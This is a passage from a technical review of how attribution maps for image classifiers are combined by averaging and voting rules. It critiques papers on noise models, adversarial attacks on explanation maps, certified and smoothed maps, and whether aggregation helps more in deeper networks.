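The Schulze method also starts from pairwise comparisons, and it resolves cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) defines the strength of a chain of wins as the smallest margin in it, and ranks A above B if the strongest chain from A to B is stronger than the strongest chain back. Suppose that, among nine methods, A beats B by 7 to 2, B beats C by 6 to 3 and C beats A by 5 to 4, so the margins are 5, 3 and 1. C beats A directly with a strength of 1, but the chain from A through B to C has a strength of 3, so A ranks above C and the result is ABC. When the majorities form no cycle, as in the example with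 four patches, the Schulze method and Kemeny-Young both return the majority order.

### A true ranking with noise

Voting theory can justify these rules if the votes are noisy copies of one true ranking $\pi^*$. Xu and colleagues state two assumptions. The rankings must be independent of one another, and the probability of a ranking $\pi$ must fall exponentially with its distance $d$ from the true one:

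$$P(\pi\mid\pi^*) \propto \exp\left[-\gamma\, d(\pi,\pi^*)\right]$$

A larger $\gamma$ means less noise. Independence allows the probabilities of the votes to be multiplied, which adds up the distances in the exponent:

$$P(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n\mid\pi^*) \propto \exp\Big[-\gamma\sum_{j} d(\pi_j,\pi^*)\Big]$$

The most likely true ranking is therefore the one with the smallest total distance to the votes. If $d$ is the Kendall distance, this is the Kemeny-Young ranking. If each extra disagreement halves the probability in the example, ABCD (total distance 6) is twice as likely to be the true ranking as ACBD (7) and 32 times as likely as DBCA (11). *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?* (Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah, 2015) proves that no rule needs fewer votes than Kemeny-Young to recover the true ranking under this model.

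Other distances lead to other rules. If $d$ is the sum of squared differences in rank, sorting the patches by their average rank minimizes the total distance, and this rule is the Borda count. Xu and colleagues give the sum of absolute differences as an example of $d$, but the rule it leads to is not among their four. The phrase "the noise model" therefore covers several models, and a set of methods may fit one better than another.

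Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, asked which voting rules return the most likely outcome under some noise model with independent votes. Every rule that gives a fixed number of points for each place does, including Borda and reciprocal rank fusion. For other rules, they check whether two groups of votes that each produce the same ranking also produce it when combined. A maximum likelihood rule must pass this check because the product of two likelihoods that peak at the same ranking also peaks there.

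Conitzer and Sandholm don't cover the Schulze method, but a small example shows that it fails their check. Each entry is the margin by which the first patch beats the second, and is negative if the first patch loses.

| Pair | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | −6 | 2 | −4 |
| A against C | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| A against D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B against C | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| B against D | −8 | 20 | 12 |
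| C against D | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Schulze ranking | ABCD | ABCD | BACD |

In group 1, A loses to B directly but ranks above it through the chain A, C, D, B, which has a strength of 8. Group 2 also ranks A first, but its large majority for B over D breaks that chain when the groups are combined. Therefore, no model with independent votes can always make the Schulze ranking the most likely one. The method has a weaker guarantee, since Caragiannis and colleagues show that any rule that follows consistent majorities recovers the true ranking given enough independent votes, but ten attribution methods may be too few.

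These models also assume that every vote is equally noisy. If one attribution method is much better than the others, a rule that weights all the methods equally can do worse than that method alone.

### Similar methods as voters

Xu and colleagues combined ten methods: Saliency, Input times Gradient, Guided Backpropagation, Deconvolution, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Occlusion, Feature Ablation, GradientSHAP and a version of DeepLIFT that estimates SHAP values. They accept that these are not independent, because all ten explain the same network. The formulas also overlap. Five multiply a gradient or something like it by the pixel values or their difference from a baseline, which gives this approach half the votes. Schulze proves that adding near-copies of a candidate doesn't change the result of the Schulze method, but this doesn't protect against near-copies of a voter.

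To test whether dependence matters, Xu and colleagues split the training data into separate parts, trained a network on each and combined the networks' explanations. They found no meaningful difference from combining networks trained on the same data, and concluded that dependence does little harm in practice. But separate training data removes only one source of dependence. The attribution formulas were still related, and errors from the formulas would have affected both versions equally.

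In theory, some voting rules can recover the true ranking even when votes are correlated. Procaccia, Shah and Sodomka (2015), in *Ranked Voting on Social Networks*, model voters who form their opinions in noisy conversations with their neighbours. As the number of voters grows, Kemeny-Young and the Schulze method recover the true ranking under mild conditions, even if some conversations are noisier than others. Many rules based on the places of items in each voter's ranking, the family that includes Borda, lose this guarantee when the noise is unequal. However, the model assumes that conversations are right on average, so the result doesn't cover errors that most attribution methods share.

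### Filtering the methods

The true ranking is unknown, so Xu and colleagues use the combined ranking in its place to check the noise model. For each image, they combine the rankings from the top $n$ methods and measure the distance from each method's ranking to the combined one. They then use a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which is based on the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to compare the distribution of these distances with the exponential model. The filtered ensemble uses the smallest $n$ that passes the test.

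This procedure measures whether the methods' rankings cluster around their own consensus, not around the true ranking. The combined ranking also depends on the rankings under test, so distances to it tend to be smaller than distances to an independent reference. This effect is strong with few methods, and with a single method every distance is zero.

The shape of the distribution raises another difficulty. The model makes each individual ranking less likely as its distance grows, but there are more rankings at moderate distances than at small ones. For four patches, the numbers of rankings at Kendall distances 0 to 6 are 1, 3, 5, 6, 5, 3 and 1. If each extra disagreement halves the probability, the chances of these distances are:

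| Distance | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 20% | 30% | 25% | 15% | 6% | 2% | 0.3% |

The chance of a given distance rises before it falls, while an exponential curve falls from the start. With 256 patches, the peak usually lies far from zero. A correct test must account for the number of rankings at each distance. According to *Sequential Rank and Preference Learning with the Bayesian Mallows Model* (2024), exact counts are available for up to 50 items for the sum of absolute differences and up to 20 for the sum of squares, and longer rankings need approximations. Xu and colleagues don't describe such a correction. If they compared the raw distances with an exponential curve, methods that followed the model could fail the test, and a small set of similar methods could pass because their distances are close to zero.

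They also don't report how they ordered the methods to find the top $n$, how many methods remained or what significance level they used. The level matters because the test rejects even small differences when the sample is large. With 50,000 independent distances, a gap of 0.6 percentage points between the two distributions is enough to reject at the usual 5% level. Real attribution maps are unlikely to match a simple formula that closely.

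### Results on ResNet-18

Xu and colleagues tested ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 on ImageNet and three medical datasets (blood cells, skin lesions and breast ultrasound). The paper includes results only for ResNet-18, on 50,000 ImageNet photographs and the 2,005 test images of DermaMNIST, the skin lesion dataset. They refer readers to their online repository for the rest.

The main test replaced the 20 highest-ranked patches, about 8% of an ImageNet photograph, with the dataset's average colour. In the table below, "accuracy" is the share of images the network still classifies correctly, and "kept" is the share of predictions that stay the same. Lower values are better in every column.

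| Combination | ImageNet, accuracy | ImageNet, kept | Skin lesions, accuracy | Skin lesions, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Simple averaging, all ten | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Borda, all ten | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Borda, filtered | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Fusion, all ten | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Fusion, filtered | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
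| Schulze, all ten | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Schulze, filtered | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Kemeny-Young, all ten | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Kemeny-Young, filtered | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

On ImageNet accuracy, no combination of all ten methods beats the best single method, and the Schulze method does worse than simple averaging. After filtering, all four rules beat the best single method by two to four percentage points. Sampling error can't explain this lead if Xu and colleagues used all 50,000 photographs, since the standard error of each figure would be about 0.2 points. The lead on the skin lesions is similar in size but less certain, because the standard errors are about 1.1 points.

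The test uses only one removal level, the top 20 patches. Masking these patches has the same effect whatever their order, so the test measures how well each rule selects them but not how well it ranks them.

### The direction of the consistency measure

The columns for predictions kept need justification because the paper's definitions conflict with the direction of its scores. Xu and colleagues define their accuracy measure as the decrease in performance after masking, and their consistency measure, $C_d$, as the percentage of predictions that change. Masking the top patches of a good map should make both values large, yet the paper marks lower values as better.

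The consistency measure must be the share of predictions that stay the same, so lower is better when the top patches are masked. This follows from the opposite test, which masks everything except the top patches. For the best single method on the skin lesions, the accuracy measure in that test is 0.73 and the consistency measure is 0.98. Xu and colleagues' conclusion holds only if the accuracy measure is the accuracy after masking. If 98% of predictions had changed, at least 71% of the images would have been wrong before masking and right afterwards, so the network's accuracy on intact images would have been at most 29%. It is not credible that masking would more than double the accuracy of a fine-tuned network.

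On this reading, every ensemble does worse than the best single method on ImageNet, with $C_d$ at 0.37 or more against 0.34, and filtering makes Kemeny-Young slightly worse. This contradicts the claim of a consistent improvement, unless the 0.34 is a misprint. It may be one, because it equals the accuracy in the same row, whereas in every other row $C_d$, the share of predictions kept, is 0.06 to 0.12 higher than the accuracy. With a gap of that size, the value would be 0.40 to 0.46, and filtered Borda, fusion and Schulze would all beat it. On the skin lesions, all four filtered rules beat the best single method on $C_d$. The same table contains another suspicious figure, a robustness score of 0.698 for the skin lesions, where no other entry in the column exceeds 0.015.

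The remaining measures support the claim less well. When Xu and colleagues masked the complement of the top patches, nearly every ImageNet combination had the same accuracy, 0.62. They also measured how much the accuracy score worsens when the methods rank the patches of a noisy image. With salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, the score worsened less for the filtered rules than for the best single method on ImageNet (0.297 to 0.313 against 0.332) but more on the skin lesions (0.066 to 0.099 against 0.033). The conclusion's phrase "reliable and robust improvements across datasets" is too strong for these results.

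### Voting or selection

Filtering removes weak methods before the vote, so the gain may come from their removal rather than from voting. Filtering improves each rule's ImageNet accuracy by three to eight points, while the four filtered rules differ by only two points even though they work quite differently. Mahlau and Nolde found something similar for plain averages, where averaging only two of their seven methods gave the best deletion score.

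The obvious control is a simple average of the same filtered set, but Xu and colleagues report simple averaging only for all ten methods. A useful second control would be the top $n$ methods for several values of $n$, whether or not they pass the test. The results would support the theory if the ensemble improved only when the methods fitted the noise model, but the noise model would be unnecessary if the ensemble improved steadily as the weakest methods were removed.

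Selection and theory partly overlap as explanations. The models assume equally noisy votes, and removing the worst methods makes the remaining ones more alike in quality, so equal votes become more reasonable. A user could also keep every method and give the better ones more weight, as the optimised mixtures of scores do. *Multi-criteria rank-based aggregation for explainable AI* (Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo, 2025) proposes a version of this for ranks, with weights that balance several quality metrics.

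## Attacks on averaged maps, and smoothing as an alternative

Averages and votes are meant to reduce errors that arise by accident. An attacker causes errors on purpose, by changing the map but not the prediction. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, write the aim as

$$f(x')\approx f(x),\qquad \Phi(x')\neq\Phi(x)$$

where $x'$ is the altered image and $\Phi$ the attribution map. They credit the first such attack to Ghorbani and colleagues, who targeted gradient-based maps of convolutional networks. Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) went further and made the map of one image resemble the map of a quite different image, although a viewer could not tell the altered photograph from the original.

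### Why a small change can move a map

A ReLU network is continuous and piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each linear region of the input space and jumps at the boundaries. For example, a network can compute the maximum of two pixels, $f=\max(a,b)$, as $b+\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$. At $a=0.501$ and $b=0.500$ the gradient is (1, 0), so Saliency gives all the importance to pixel $a$. Lowering $a$ by 0.002 changes the output by only 0.001, but the gradient becomes (0, 1) and all the importance moves to pixel $b$. A large image classifier has millions of ReLUs, so many boundaries lie close to any photograph.

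Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derive the link between curvature and stability for a network with one layer, $f(x)=H(w\cdot x)$:

$$\lVert\nabla f(x')-\nabla f(x)\rVert\le \sup_z|H''(z)|\;\lVert w\rVert^2\,\lVert x'-x\rVert$$

The second derivative $H''$ measures how sharply the activation function bends. The ReLU has a corner at zero, so $H''$ has no finite bound there. Dombrowski and colleagues made maps harder to manipulate by replacing the ReLU with softplus, a similar function with a rounded corner. Rieger and Hansen object in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* that the maps then explain a different network from the one that makes the predictions. They propose averaging maps as a defence that leaves the network unchanged.

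### Two attacks on VGG-16

Rieger and Hansen assume an attacker who knows the network's architecture and weights and controls the image, but can't change the network. The attacker wants the map to look like another image's map. They ran their tests on a pretrained VGG-16 with 100 images.

In the first test, the attacker doesn't know which attribution method the defender uses. Rieger and Hansen altered images to manipulate their Guided Backpropagation maps, then computed LRP maps of the same images. On most images, the LRP map moved much less towards the target than the Guided Backpropagation map did. If an attack moves only one of three maps, their average moves a third as far.

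Other work suggests that this protection is unreliable. Baniecki and Biecek describe attacks on one gradient-based method that also fool others, and cite evidence that smoother networks are less vulnerable to such transfer. In *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (2022), attacks transferred to other methods and networks were less effective than direct attacks but more effective than random changes. Those experiments used text rather than images, but they are still a reason not to rely on keeping the method secret.

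In the second test, the attacker knows the exact mixture and targets the average itself. Rieger and Hansen averaged LRP, Guided Backpropagation and Saliency. They attacked Integrated Gradients only on its own, because it takes about thirty times as long to compute. They measured how much more similar the attack made each map to its target:

| Map under attack | Rise in correlation | Rise in overlap of top 10% of pixels | Change in squared error ($\times 10^{-9}$) | Mean squared change to the image |
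|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.74 | 0.40 | −0.92 | 0.0027 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.77 | 0.42 | −3.25 | 0.0110 |
| LRP | 0.81 | 0.49 | −1.45 | 0.0047 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.82 | 0.47 | −1.76 | 0.0102 |
| AGG-Mean | 0.54 | 0.24 | −0.89 | 0.0013 |

For a perfectly robust map, the first three columns would be zero. The averaged map is more robust than any individual method's map, but the attacker still achieves about two thirds to three quarters of the rise in correlation that it achieves against individual methods, and half to three fifths of the rise in overlap.

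The averaged map and Saliency differ little when measured by squared error. Rieger and Hansen found informally that squared error matches visible changes poorly, probably because of outliers. It also depends on scale, because an attack can't reduce the distance between two maps by more than the starting distance, and the averaged maps of two images may already be closer together than their Guided Backpropagation maps.

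The correlations have a similar problem. A rise from 0.10 to 0.84 counts as 0.74 and a rise from 0.30 to 0.84 as only 0.54, although both attacks end equally close to the target. Subtracting the starting correlation accounts for how similar a map already was to the target, but a map that starts closer also has less room to rise, because a correlation cannot exceed 1. The table would be easier to interpret if it also listed the final correlations.

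A more serious doubt is that the attack on the average may have been weaker. The last column shows that it altered the images less than half as much as the attack on Saliency and about an eighth as much as the attack on Guided Backpropagation. Rieger and Hansen also chose the attack's settings for the average separately. They take the small change to the images as further support for averaging, but a fair comparison would allow the same amount of change for every method, or plot the attacker's success against that amount.

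### The follow-up of 2020

*A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations* (Rieger and Hansen, 2020) presents averaging mainly as a defence. Its main table has the same figures as before, so it does not report a second experiment. A rise in correlation of 0.54 does not justify the abstract's claim that the network "becomes robust against manipulation", even if the attacker knows the weights and the methods.

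Both papers also report an attack with another aim, which is to remove all importance from a square in the middle of the map. The figures differ:

| Map under attack | Importance left in the square, 2019 paper | Importance left in the square, 2020 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 20% | 6% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 2% | 2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 21% | 4% |
| LRP | 2% | 1% |
| AGG-Mean | 31% | 14% |

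Both papers describe the square in the same way, but before the attack it contained 9% to 11% of each map's importance in the first paper and 34% to 41% in the second. The reason for this difference is unclear. The averaged map ranks first in both papers, but the attack still removes 69% to 86% of the importance that map showed in the square.

Later descriptions sometimes oversimplify the defence. Baniecki and Biecek attribute the average's resistance to the attacker targeting only one method, which fits the transfer test but not the main table. Nobody appears to have published a stronger attack on an averaged image map since. *eXIAA* (2025) attacks individual methods such as Saliency and Integrated Gradients, and *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) extends attacks on explanations to models that combine images and text. The lack of later attacks on averages is weak evidence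 that they are safe, because few people seem to have tried to attack them.

### Does averaging methods smooth the map?

Rieger and Hansen suggest that averaging maps from different methods smooths the result much as SmoothGrad does, but with less computation. Their average uses three maps of one image, while SmoothGrad uses dozens of maps of noisy copies. They did not measure the smoothness of the averaged map or attack SmoothGrad for comparison.

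SmoothGrad averages over neighbouring images, so it covers both sides of a boundary. In the example with $\max(a,b)$, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each pixel gives a map of about (0.503, 0.497) before the attack and (0.497, 0.503) after it. Averaging the maps from different methods uses only the image itself. In the same example, Saliency and Input times Gradient, each scaled to sum to one, both jump from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and so does their average.

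An average of methods therefore helps only if the maps jump in different directions. Its worst case is still limited. If $\Phi_j$ are the $J$ scaled maps, $\bar\Phi$ is their average and $x'$ ranges over all the alterations the attacker may use, the triangle inequality gives

$$\max_{x'}\lVert\bar\Phi(x')-\bar\Phi(x)\rVert\le\frac{1}{J}\sum_j\max_{x'}\lVert\Phi_j(x')-\Phi_j(x)\rVert$$

An attacker can't move the averaged map further than the average of the methods' worst cases, but may move it further than the steadiest method's worst case. To approach the limit, a single altered image has to be nearly the worst case for every method and move all their maps in the same direction. This is hard to do, which may explain the VGG-16 result without any smoothing.

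The experiment also covers only one network and one mixture of three methods, all of which work backwards through the layers. Rieger and Hansen left out Grad-CAM because they wanted methods already known to be vulnerable. They didn't attack AGG-Var either, since dividing by the standard deviation makes the attack hard to optimise. That difficulty might hinder an attacker, but a better optimiser may overcome it. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) includes the appropriate kind of test for another smoothing scheme, with an attacker who adapts to the defence.

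### Attackers who change the network

Rieger and Hansen mention a company that wants to hide discrimination in its hiring. Such a company owns the network, so it can alter the weights as well as the inputs. Heo and colleagues (2019) studied this threat, and their attacks worked on all the attribution methods considered, according to Rieger and Hansen.

*Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) trained digit classifiers so that their gradients pointed to an irrelevant patch in the top left corner, with no loss of accuracy. The manipulation targeted only the plain gradient, but SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps also became uninterpretable. Averaging these maps would keep their shared error, and smoothing does not help if the gradient is misleading throughout the neighbourhood of the input.

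Baniecki and Biecek describe a manipulated network whose Grad-CAM maps look normal until a particular sticker appears in the image. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) trains networks to produce misleading class activation maps that highlight the edges of the image but cover as much of it as maps from earlier networks. An auditor who checks only whether maps look reasonable on a few images could miss such manipulation, whether or not the maps are averaged.

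### Certified maps

*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that guarantees that no small change to the image will alter certain parts of a map, whereas a test can show only that a particular attack failed. The method marks the top $K$% of pixels as important for each of 100 noisy copies of the image. A pixel gets the label "important" if its probability of being in the top group is above 75%, "unimportant" if its probability of being outside that group is above 75%, and no label otherwise.

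A slight shift of the image hardly changes the cloud of noisy copies around it, so a probability above 75% can't fall below 50%. The labels hold for every change of total size below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi_N^{-1}(\tau)=0.15\times0.674\approx0.10$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $\tau$ is the 75% threshold and $\Phi_N^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares over all pixel values. Because the probabilities are estimates, the guarantee has a confidence level of 99.9%.

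Anani and colleagues certified twelve methods on five ImageNet networks using 100 images. On ResNet-18, RISE had the most certified pixels at the input layer, followed by LRP. Saliency, Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and Input times Gradient had almost none. RISE and LRP also did best when the researchers deleted the certified pixels and measured the drop in the network's confidence.

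At the final layer, Saliency and Guided Backpropagation were among the most certifiable methods, but only because they produced nearly the same grid pattern for every image. When the researchers combined four photographs into one picture, these maps located the right one no better than chance, so a map can be certified as stable without being faithful.

The guaranteed radius of 0.10 is also tiny. An ImageNet photograph has about 150,000 colour values. If they run from 0 to 1, a change of that size spread evenly over them alters each by about a fifteenth of one brightness step in an ordinary image file. The attack on the average in the VGG-16 test had a size of about 14, or 140 times the radius, if it used the same scale.

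The procedure works for any attribution method, so it could certify an average, but none of the twelve methods is an average. Certifying one would show directly whether averaging increases the number of steady pixels. Sarpong and Commey still list certified attribution as an open problem in 2026. They ask for a limit on how far the whole map can change, whereas these certificates cover only whether each pixel is in the top group.

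Another line of research certifies that the prediction will not change as long as a chosen set of pixels stays fixed, however the other pixels vary within a given range. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) looks for such sets, and *FAME* (2026) searches for small ones. *FAME* notes that even for networks trained to be robust, the provably safe region on ImageNet may span only a few pixels. A set that includes nearly the whole photograph would still guarantee the prediction, but it would be useless as an explanation.

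### Gaussian smoothing

Smoothing with random noise has a cost that Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, analyse mathematically. By stability they mean that a map changes little when the network's training data change. They state that this does not imply resistance to attacks. For noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, their upper limits have the form

$$\text{instability}\le B\left(\frac{K}{\sigma}\right)^{p},\qquad \text{distance from the unsmoothed map}\le\Lambda\,\sigma\sqrt{m}$$

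Here $B$ is the limit for the plain gradient, $m$ is the number of input values, and $K$ and $\Lambda$ depend on the network. The exponent $p$ is at most 1 and depends on the training. Doubling the noise doubles the limit on the distance but at best halves the limit on instability. With very little noise, $K/\sigma$ exceeds 1, so the formula does not guarantee any improvement over the plain gradient.

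Ye and Farnia call this a trade-off between stability and fidelity, where fidelity means closeness to the unsmoothed map, not faithfulness to the network. If the plain gradient at one point is a poor guide to how the network uses the image, moving away from it may improve the explanation. Ye and Farnia recommend less smoothing for finding the cause of a single mistake, and more for discovering patterns that should hold for other networks too.

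The experiments compared maps from pairs of networks, using the structural similarity index and the overlap of the 500 highest-scoring pixels. The smoothed maps averaged 100 noisy copies. These are some of the results on ImageNet:

| Networks compared | Method | Similarity, plain | Similarity, smoothed | Overlap, plain | Overlap, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ResNet-50s, separate training data | Saliency | 0.163 | 0.227 | 0.061 | 0.122 |
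| Two ResNet-50s, separate training data | Integrated Gradients | 0.270 | 0.326 | 0.085 | 0.163 |
| Two ResNet-50s, separate training data | Grad-CAM | 0.872 | 0.846 | 0.110 | 0.158 |
| ResNet-50 and Swin | Saliency | 0.095 | 0.140 | 0.025 | 0.068 |
| Swin and ConvNeXt | Integrated Gradients | 0.268 | 0.242 | 0.053 | 0.121 |

ConvNeXt is a newer convolutional network. Smoothing raised the overlap in all 16 comparisons and the similarity in 13, but the overlap was still at most 0.221, so the networks' maps still did not agree. Smoothing is the only alternative here with direct evidence across architectures. The experiments did not include an average of methods, so we don't know how smoothing compares with AGG-Mean.

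### Changing the training

A developer who can retrain the network can try to make its gradient steadier. Baniecki and Biecek review several such defences, including one by Dombrowski and colleagues that penalises curvature during training. Bhusal and colleagues studied adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered to cause as much error as possible. Adversarial training is usually meant to protect predictions, but it may also make the gradient smoother.

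They trained convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a subset of ImageNet with ten classes. Under random noise that left the prediction unchanged, Saliency and Integrated Gradients maps were steadier after adversarial training. A second measure, relative output stability, got worse. It takes the largest relative change in the map over small alterations that preserve the prediction, and divides by the change in the logits $z$:

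$$\mathrm{ROS}=\max_{x'}\frac{\left\lVert\dfrac{\Phi(x)-\Phi(x')}{\Phi(x)}\right\rVert}{\max\big(\lVert z(x)-z(x')\rVert,\ \epsilon_{\min}\big)}$$

The small constant $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. Lower scores are better. The last column adds a filter that blurs the feature maps after the network's first block:

| Dataset | Method | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training and blurring |
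|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Saliency | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Integrated Gradients | 7.26 | 9.19 | 8.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | Saliency | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | Integrated Gradients | 4.25 | 4.48 | 4.36 |
| ImageNette | Saliency | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| ImageNette | Integrated Gradients | 5.56 | 5.60 | 5.57 |

Bhusal and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can make maps less stable when the prediction stays the same. Their score divides the change in the map by the change in the logits, so it may rise only because adversarial training is designed to keep the output steady. If the map's change falls from 10 to 6 while the logits' change falls from 1 to 0.5, the score rises from 10 to 12 although the map has become steadier. Adversarial training also concentrates the map on fewer pixels, and dividing by attributions close to zero makes tiny changes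 look large. Reporting the numerator separately would show whether the maps really move more.

Blurring the feature maps improved every score in the table, though only barely for Saliency on CIFAR-10. It also made the attribution maps more stable under random noise, with no consistent loss of faithfulness as measured by ROAD. Bhusal and colleagues did not run a targeted attack on the maps, so their results can't be compared with those of the VGG-16 test.

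The main drawback is lower accuracy. On ImageNette, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 70.8% with adversarial training alone, and to 66.6% with adversarial training and blurring. On the other two datasets, it fell by about ten percentage points in both cases. Averaging attribution methods and adding noise to the image do not change the predictions.

In a study, 65 graduate students gave the highest ratings to maps from the blurred networks. Asked whether the map made them trust the classification, they rated their agreement at 3.14 out of 5 for the blurred networks and 2.02 for networks with ordinary training, on a scale starting at 1. The images came from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the blurred networks were about ten percentage points less accurate on these datasets.

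## Whether aggregation helps more in deeper or more complex networks

Averaging had its clearest success on ResNet-101, the deepest of the five ImageNet networks in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*. Rieger and Hansen suggest from this that the benefit of aggregation grows with the complexity of the network. They reason that the results of different attribution methods differ more on complex networks, and that averaging is more useful when they differ.

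The error identity supports the link between disagreement and benefit, but only for squared error and only in comparison with the typical method. The link between complexity and disagreement is an empirical claim. Krishna and colleagues made a similar conjecture but supported it only with tabular data. Rieger and Hansen do not report the spread between methods for any of their networks, so their only evidence is the gains from aggregation.

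### A small network for digits and clothing

For contrast with ImageNet, Rieger and Hansen trained a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, once on MNIST (handwritten digits) and once on FashionMNIST. It reached an accuracy of 99.2% on the digits and 92.5% on the clothing. They scored the maps with Sensitivity-n, which removes random sets $S$ of $n$ pixels and correlates the map's prediction with the result:

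$$\mathrm{Sensitivity}(n)=\operatorname{corr}_{|S|=n}\Big(\sum_{i\in S}\Phi_i(x),\ f_c(x)-f_c(x_{\setminus S})\Big)$$

Here $x_{\setminus S}$ is the image without the pixels in $S$. The score, where higher is better, is averaged over 1,000 test images, with 100 sets drawn for each of 15 values of $n$, from 10 to 780 of the image's 784 pixels.

AGG-Mean and AGG-Var beat every individual method on the clothing images, while AGG-Mean and Guided Backpropagation did best on the MNIST digits. Rieger and Hansen conclude that aggregation seems to help less on easy tasks such as MNIST, and suggest that attribution methods are less uncertain about simpler tasks and networks.

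This is weak evidence that aggregation helps more in deeper networks. If anything, it is a counterexample, since the average beat every single method on a four-layer network but only tied with the best one on ResNet-50. The same network was also used for both datasets, so its depth can't explain why averaging did better on clothing than on digits. Task difficulty might explain the difference, but that is a separate hypothesis.

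The size of the gains also cannot be compared with those on ImageNet, because Sensitivity-n removes scattered pixels and uses the size of the scores, whereas IROF removes superpixels in order. Rieger and Hansen also report dropping all negative scores, but only for the ImageNet networks. They warn that the test is less reliable on MNIST, where the images are nearly black and white and a "removed" pixel looks like ordinary background.

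The average did about as well as the best methods, even though two of its five components, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, did considerably worse than the other methods on both datasets. Its gain over the typical method may have been substantial, but the paper shows these results only as curves, without the numbers needed to calculate the gain.

### Gains on five ImageNet networks

That calculation is possible with the IROF scores on ImageNet. The table below gives gains in points on the 100-point scale. A random ranking scores from 50.1 (Xception) to 68.4 (VGG-19), so the last column divides the gain over the typical method by that method's lead over a random ranking.

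| Network | Layers | Weights | Gain over typical method | Gain over best single method | Gain over typical, relative to its lead over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 19 | 144 million | 3.5 | 0.5 | 24% |
| Inception | 48 | 24 million | 3.4 | 1.2 | 21% |
| ResNet-50 | 50 | 26 million | 3.0 | 0.0 | 25% |
| Xception | 71 | 23 million | 2.9 | 1.7 | 12% |
| ResNet-101 | 101 | 45 million | 4.2 | 3.3 | 26% |

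ResNet-101 has the largest gain in all three columns, but the gains of the other four networks do not clearly follow depth. The gain over the typical method falls steadily from VGG-19 to Xception, then rises again. ResNet-101's gain over the random ranking is only slightly larger than those of ResNet-50 and VGG-19.

Any trend also depends on how one measures complexity. Xception has 71 layers if each of its separable convolutions counts as two layers, and 37 if it counts as one. These are the rank correlations between complexity and gain over the five networks:

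| Measure of complexity | Gain over typical method | Gain over best single method |
|---|---|---|
| Layers, with 71 for Xception | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Layers, with 37 for Xception | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Number of weights | 0.8 | −0.2 |

With only five networks, a random order gives a correlation of at least 0.7 about once in nine tries, and at least 0.8 about once in fifteen. Someone who tried all six combinations would have a good chance of finding one that seemed to support the hypothesis.

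The comparison between the two ResNets is the most informative, because they share a design and differ mainly in depth.

| Map | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 76.2 | 75.6 | −0.6 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 80.9 | 77.6 | −3.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 76.2 | 76.0 | −0.2 |
| SmoothGrad | 77.5 | 77.7 | +0.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 78.5 | 77.8 | −0.7 |
| AGG-Mean | 80.9 | 81.1 | +0.2 |

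The average scores almost the same on VGG-19 (80.9) and ResNet-101 (81.1). Its gain over the best single method rises from 0.0 to 3.3 because Guided Backpropagation, the best method on VGG-19, does worse on ResNet-101, where Grad-CAM is best with 77.8. If Guided Backpropagation had stayed at 80.9 and the average had not changed, the gain over the best method on ResNet-101 would have been 0.2. The gain over the typical method would have been 3.5, the same as on VGG-19.

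The average held its level on the deeper network while its best component, Guided Backpropagation, lost 3.3 points, so a user of the average didn't need to predict that loss. This is a good argument for averaging, but it doesn't show that such losses become more common with depth. Guided Backpropagation is the worst of the five methods on Inception and the best on ResNet-50, although the two networks have nearly the same number of layers.

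Across the five networks, averaging improves most on the best single method when no method stands out. On ResNet-101 and Xception, the best method is only about one point better than the typical one. On ResNet-50 and VGG-19, it is three points better, and averaging improves on it little or not at all. Methods with similar scores can still produce different maps, and averaging works best when several equally good methods make different mistakes, whatever the depth of the network.

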